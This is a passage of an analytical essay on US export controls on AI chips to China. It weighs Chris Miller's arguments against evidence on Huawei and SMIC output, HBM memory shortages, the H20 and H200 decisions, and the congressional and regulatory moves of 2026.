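Miller had inferred from SMIC's production of smartphone chips that Beijing was not racing to build artificial general intelligence. Patel and colleagues also saw no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips, since other Chinese phone makers could still order theirs from TSMC.

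They also offered a commercial explanation, that phone chips were better business for SMIC. One defect can ruin a die, so a factory with many defects loses far more of its output making large AI dies than small phone dies. Heim pointed out that manufacturers usually try a new process on phone chips first, and that what SMIC learns from them will later improve its AI chips.

The memory shortage is a more serious problem for Miller's inference. If SMIC could already make more Ascend dies than Huawei had memory for, replacing phone chips with Ascend dies would only have produced more unfinished AI processors. Beijing could therefore have let SMIC keep making phone chips even if it was racing as hard as it could. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reported that Huawei told a meeting in October 2026 that it had shipped over 100 million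 products with its own Kirin processors since 2023. As long as HBM remains scarce, that figure is weak evidence of how much Beijing cares about AI.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Opponents argue that the controls push China to replace American chips sooner, and Huawei's spending fits this account. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei has built its own factories and set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. Heim, who supported the H20 ban, accepted that the United States had in effect told Huawei, through its policy, to produce its own chips and that there was "no going back".

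The H20 decision affected only one of several controls. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, before it restricted any sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China. That gave Huawei a strong reason to find other factories, and it would still have that reason if Nvidia sold H20s to Alibaba. Patel and colleagues add that China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the export controls.

More effort has also not produced more chips so far. The same study forecast that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, but only about 300,000 without foreign HBM. On that forecast, the memory controls prevented more than nine tenths of the possible output. SemiAnalysis favours strict controls and the figure assumes no smuggling, so it is probably an upper limit. Still, the forecast would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion that controls on parts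 and tools reduced Huawei's output in the short run.

The opponents have a better case over a longer period. CXMT began developing advanced HBM as early as 2024, and Patel and colleagues thought that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year if CXMT used less than half of its wafers for them. Once that happens, the United States will have lost much of its ability to limit Huawei's production, and the controls will have helped persuade China to fund the effort.

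In his testimony, Miller agreed with Trump administration officials that if China came close to catching up in both the quality and quantity of its chips, it could export them below the market price and win customers in other countries. He called this "a real concern" but saw little evidence that China was close.

### Huawei, SMIC and Chinese memory in late 2026

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so nobody can check the forecasts for 2026 directly. The evidence on memory is better. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so CXMT must make roughly 2 to 3.5 times as many chips to get the same number of working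 ones. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. The Investor, a Korean business site, cited an estimate that CXMT was three to five years behind the leaders, who had already moved on to HBM4.

Reuters' sources said CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory to raise their output. The designers were also buying HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. This shortage is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted, and it supports Miller's emphasis on Korean memory. It also makes it unlikely that Huawei made anywhere near the millions of chips that SMIC's capacity might have allowed.

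Huawei's designs have advanced faster than expected. McGuire had written that the company would have nothing more powerful than the H200 until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that the training version would arrive three quarters early, which suggests the start of 2027. In December 2025 Miller had listed a surprise in chip quality as a risk that hardly any credible analyst expected in the short run. The earlier launch is a small surprise of this kind, though the chip will still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei also admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand.

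Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, nevertheless said that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relays a report in The Register. The claim relies on Huawei's own data, but it is very likely true because both governments have restricted Nvidia's sales. Schneider had warned on ChinaTalk against reading much into such market shares. When the leading supplier has to leave, its rivals' share rises even if they make no more chips.

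Miller's worry about cheap exports has not yet come true. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But Reuters found that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive. A company that cannot fill its orders at home has little reason to sell abroad at a loss, unless Beijing pays it to. The risk of cheap exports will grow if CXMT solves its production problems.

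## Which American firms gain, and the move to stronger chips

In his Washington Post column of 10 December 2025, Miller argued that American technology firms have different interests in chip sales to China, because an export ban that costs one firm sales can protect another from Chinese competition. People who favor the sales often equate Nvidia's interests with America's.

### Who loses and who gains from a ban

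An AI service depends on several industries. Toolmakers sell machines to chip factories, which make chips for designers such as Nvidia. Cloud companies fill data centres with those chips and rent them to AI developers, who train and run models on them. Miller asked at which of these levels the United States should impose controls. An export ban takes revenue from the American firms that sell the product, but it helps American firms whose Chinese competitors need it.

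Limits on chipmaking tools hurt the companies that make the tools but help chip producers by holding back their Chinese competitors. That benefit shrinks if other countries sell similar tools. Miller cited a report by the House committee on China that found Japanese and European controls weaker than American ones. Chinese factories could therefore buy tools abroad that American companies were not allowed to sell them, which meant lost sales for American toolmakers and less protection for chip producers.

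Limits on AI chips hurt Nvidia and AMD but help American cloud companies, because the limits make it harder for Alibaba and Huawei to offer AI services from their own data centres. Miller was thinking mainly of customers outside China. He had told ChinaTalk in August that the United States would lose political influence if other countries relied on Chinese AI providers, including their clouds. Foreign suppliers are less of a problem for limits on AI chips, since Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace the restricted ones.

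Miller's column covered only chips, but the same reasoning applies to cloud services. If the US banned renting computing power to Chinese firms, data-centre owners would lose some customers, while American developers whose models compete with Chinese ones would benefit. Microsoft and Amazon, which gain from a ban on chip exports, could lose from a ban on rentals.

Anthropic buys computing power and sells access to its models, so a ban on chip exports costs it no sales and slows its Chinese rivals. Miller was not surprised that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the controls, as he had for several years. Microsoft's support was more surprising, because it and Oracle had loudly opposed the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which put limits on chip sales to more than 150 countries. Miller said some of the big technology firms had switched sides. But Microsoft's two positions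 are compatible, because the diffusion rule could restrict where an American company built its own data centres, while a ban on sales to China restricts its competitors.

Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act. As Miller described it, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to give 30 days' notice before approving sales of high-end AI chips to China, and Congress could have blocked the sales. He did not mention that the bill would also have given American customers priority for scarce chips, though he did point to several years of chip shortages. A cloud company that cannot get enough chips has reason to support such a bill even if it does not fear Alibaba, so the endorsements are only moderate evidence for his explanation.

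Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, gives a similar account of who gains but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that AI labs want protection from competition, and that the controls they support push Chinese firms towards local suppliers, which strengthens America's rival. Miller's argument explains why firms lobby as they do, but he needs a separate argument about national power, which he made to the Senate, to show that the country also gains.

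### The H200 and the 25% fee

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue, compared with 15% for the H20. Allowing H200 sales was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 is a strong chip for training as well as inference.

On PBS News Hour the next day, Miller gave two reasons for the change. He thought Trump had been persuaded that the sales would bring chip companies and the government enough money to be in the national interest. Some people in Washington also believed sales would discourage China from developing its own chips. Supporters said the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. Miller agreed that it was not the most advanced chip but said it was much better than anything China could obtain in volume.

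On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that smuggled these same chips. The department called the chips "integral to modern military applications", and Miller agreed that they were important. He told PBS he was concerned about security because the country with the best military AI would probably have the strongest military, and the country whose firms led in AI would gain the kind of leverage that Google and Facebook had given the United States.

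In his column, Miller also questioned the deal on financial grounds. He wrote that big technology firms often earn margins above 25% on cloud AI services. If Chinese companies used American chips to win that business, the rest of the American industry would lose profits.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the fee is a share of the chip's price and the margin is a share of what customers later pay for the service. Suppose Chinese cloud companies buy $10 billion worth of H200s and take in $20 billion in revenue from them over the chips' lifetime. The U.S. government collects $2.5 billion. If American cloud companies would otherwise have won all of that business at a 30% margin, they lose $6 billion in profit. On these figures, their lost profit would exceed the fee if they would otherwise have won more than about 42% of the business.

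The calculation should also include Nvidia's profit. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, Nvidia earns $7 billion before the fee. The fee only moves part of that to the Treasury, so the American gain is still $7 billion. That is more than the cloud companies could lose, even if they would otherwise have won every customer.

The result is different when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell all the chips it makes, it would have earned about the same $7 billion from American buyers, who would then have made their own $6 billion from the services. A sale to China then adds little to the national total, whatever the fee, unless Chinese buyers pay more. Miller's financial argument is therefore much stronger during a shortage. The H200 is an older design, but it uses advanced memory and factory capacity that could go into newer chips, so selling it probably uses up some scarce supply.

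Miller gave no sales figures. Testing his claim would require the number of H200s sold, their price and production cost, and the share that went to companies selling AI services to others. The most important figure would be how much those companies earned from customers who would otherwise have paid an American firm. Those earnings are probably small inside China, where American cloud companies have little business, and larger in Southeast Asia or the Middle East. The comparison is still mostly hypothetical because Beijing has let in so few H200s.

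### Miller's forecast about Congress

In August 2025 Miller told Gordon that pushback against the H20 decision would probably discourage any further weakening of controls. Gordon's article quoted objections to the revenue deal from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat.

Opposition then grew well beyond that committee. Jim Banks, a Republican senator close to Trump, introduced the GAIN AI Act, and the Senate passed it in its version of the annual defence bill. Miller listed supporters as far apart politically as Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren. He thought such efforts had got further than expected because large technology companies backed them.

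But the White House lobbied against the provision, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Trump allowed H200 sales anyway. Miller had correctly predicted that Congress would object, but he was wrong to think its objections would restrain the president.

There were already reasons in August to doubt that the deal would be a one-off. Trump had said he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asking why the revenue-sharing model should not spread to other industries. But Miller had said only "likely", and the other analysts Gordon interviewed also saw the deal as a one-off.

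Miller's comments in December help explain the mistake. He told PBS that Congress had long left export controls to the executive branch. Its members could criticise a licence, but they could not stop it without a new law, and Trump opposed the most promising bill. In August Miller had expected pressure from Congress to prevent looser controls, but by December he thought looser controls might provoke Congress to act. He noted that the GAIN AI Act could return and that two senators, Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons, had introduced the Safe Chips Act, which would write chip controls into law.

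### Why computing power mattered to him

Six days before the H200 announcement, Miller told a Senate subcommittee that large-scale sales of advanced chips would undermine America's lead in computing power. Because this objection depends on quantity, it would not rule out selling a few thousand H200s. It also leaves unclear whether an inference chip like the H20 counts as advanced.

Miller expected AI to change the economy through use in many industries over many years. He said he was sceptical of an "AGI threshold", a sudden leap in technological progress. He expected AI to raise productivity, create technology companies with worldwide reach and make other countries dependent on data centres they do not control. He thought the country that led in supplying these services would gain political influence, so the United States should protect its lead in computing power even if no sudden leap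 occurred.

In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate makes Miller's expectation of gradual change less secure than it was when he testified, though it does not establish that a sudden leap is coming.

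The premise has consequences that Miller did not draw out. If widespread use decides who leads, the capacity to run models matters at least as much as the capacity to train them, and the H20 is more important than its weak computing power suggests. But a long contest gives China time to develop its own chips and memory. A lead of three or four years could be decisive if AI were about to improve suddenly, but would matter less if the benefits arrive over decades. Miller's best answer is probably the one he gave PBS about Google and Facebook, since companies that establish themselves early can keep their position for a long time.

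He also told the Senate that computing power was only one of three inputs. China leads in electricity, and he said American firms already could not fully use their chip advantage because they lacked enough power. Large data centres in Virginia reportedly faced waits of up to seven years to connect to the grid, while some analyses suggested that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. This strengthens the case against large sales, because chips are the input China lacks.

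Miller thought the American lead was fragile in the third input, talented people. He cited an estimate that in 2023, 47% of the world's leading AI researchers came from China but only 28% worked there. He warned that fewer were now moving to the United States. His main recommendation to Congress, which was separate from export controls, was to make it easier for American companies to hire the best people from abroad.

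### Miller's statements in 2026

Miller continued to defend controls the following year. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) reports that, in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University on 26 February, Miller suggested that without past controls China might already have become a global leader in AI. Asked what winning would mean for the United States, he named rapid use of AI, higher productivity, leading companies with influence over the rules, and faster adoption by the military and intelligence services, all without upsetting global stability. He did not mention reaching AGI first, which is consistent with his Senate testimony.

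Miller's April testimony to the US-China Commission was about cars, so it is not evidence of his views on chip sales. According to USCC's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), he warned that internet-connected vehicles with Chinese parts or software could allow espionage and sabotage, and he asked Congress to strengthen the legal basis for restricting them. He also saw China's limits on where some American-made cars may drive as a sign that Beijing takes such risks seriously. That makes it easier to believe that security fears had some part in Beijing's objections to Nvidia's H20.

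Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia on 12 November and his return eleven days later prompted several columns and interviews. In The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026), published between the two events, Miller noted that a summit in Shenzhen had ended without extending the trade truce between China and the United States, which was due to expire in January. He expected AI supply chains to become the main area of conflict, from chipmaking tools to the rare earth minerals inside them. His testimony a year earlier had been mostly about American advantages, but he now wrote that both governments were looking for weaknesses to exploit. This is closer to how the H20 reversal came about, since Lutnick had linked it to China's rare earth magnets.

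*The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), a commentary from Miller's think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, says the most important question for Chinese companies about Huang's return was whether he would resume his support for China's AI ambitions. Nvidia and its Chinese customers share an interest in looser rules, as Miller's argument about the supply chain implies.

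Miller made his strongest claim for the controls in a podcast recorded on 1 December, *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington* (The Long Game Podcast, 2026). He said that without the controls China would now be the world's second-largest manufacturer of leading-edge chips, behind Taiwan and far ahead of Korea and the United States. This is plausible, but making chips depends mainly on access to tools. The claim would justify restrictions on lithography machines, and is little evidence of whether banning the H20 or H200 did any good.

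In the same interview, in December 2025, Miller said he had seen no evidence of Nvidia chips being smuggled to China on a scale large enough to affect the strategic balance. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, roughly the number of H100s whose computing power Chinese firms were estimated to rent abroad in 2026. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of where chips go, but if it is even half right, Miller underestimated the problem.

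### The overseas data-centre rule and the bills in Congress

Washington acted on the rentals first. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) dates the new rule to four days after Huang resigned. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes a gap Miller pointed out to the Senate a year earlier.

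It could matter more than the H20 ban did. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. Miller wrote in The Straits Times that the rule had caused Chinese AI stocks to slump.

The rule also moves the controls from the sale of chips to their use, which changes who loses money. Nvidia may sell fewer chips to foreign data centres, and the owners of those data centres lose Chinese customers. American AI developers lose little and benefit because the rule slows their competitors. The rule is a good example of Mueller's argument that Washington cannot use computing power as a chokepoint without controlling more and more of the digital economy.

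Congress may go further. Patel, Doug and colleagues reported that the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would give the government clear legal authority to control remote use of restricted chips. They expected this bill or a similar one to advance with Huang gone. After he returned, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (*No Red Flags*, 2026) wrote that "the status quo is not coming back" and still expected more legislation.

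According to analysts cited in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), the Democratic-led Congress that takes office in January 2027 is poised to tighten chip controls, while the White House wants steady relations with Beijing. The bills will need Trump's signature unless they attract enough votes to override a veto. The Washington Sun reported in December 2026 that lawmakers considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill were seeking his approval before going ahead. The GAIN AI Act had failed a year earlier because the White House opposed it.
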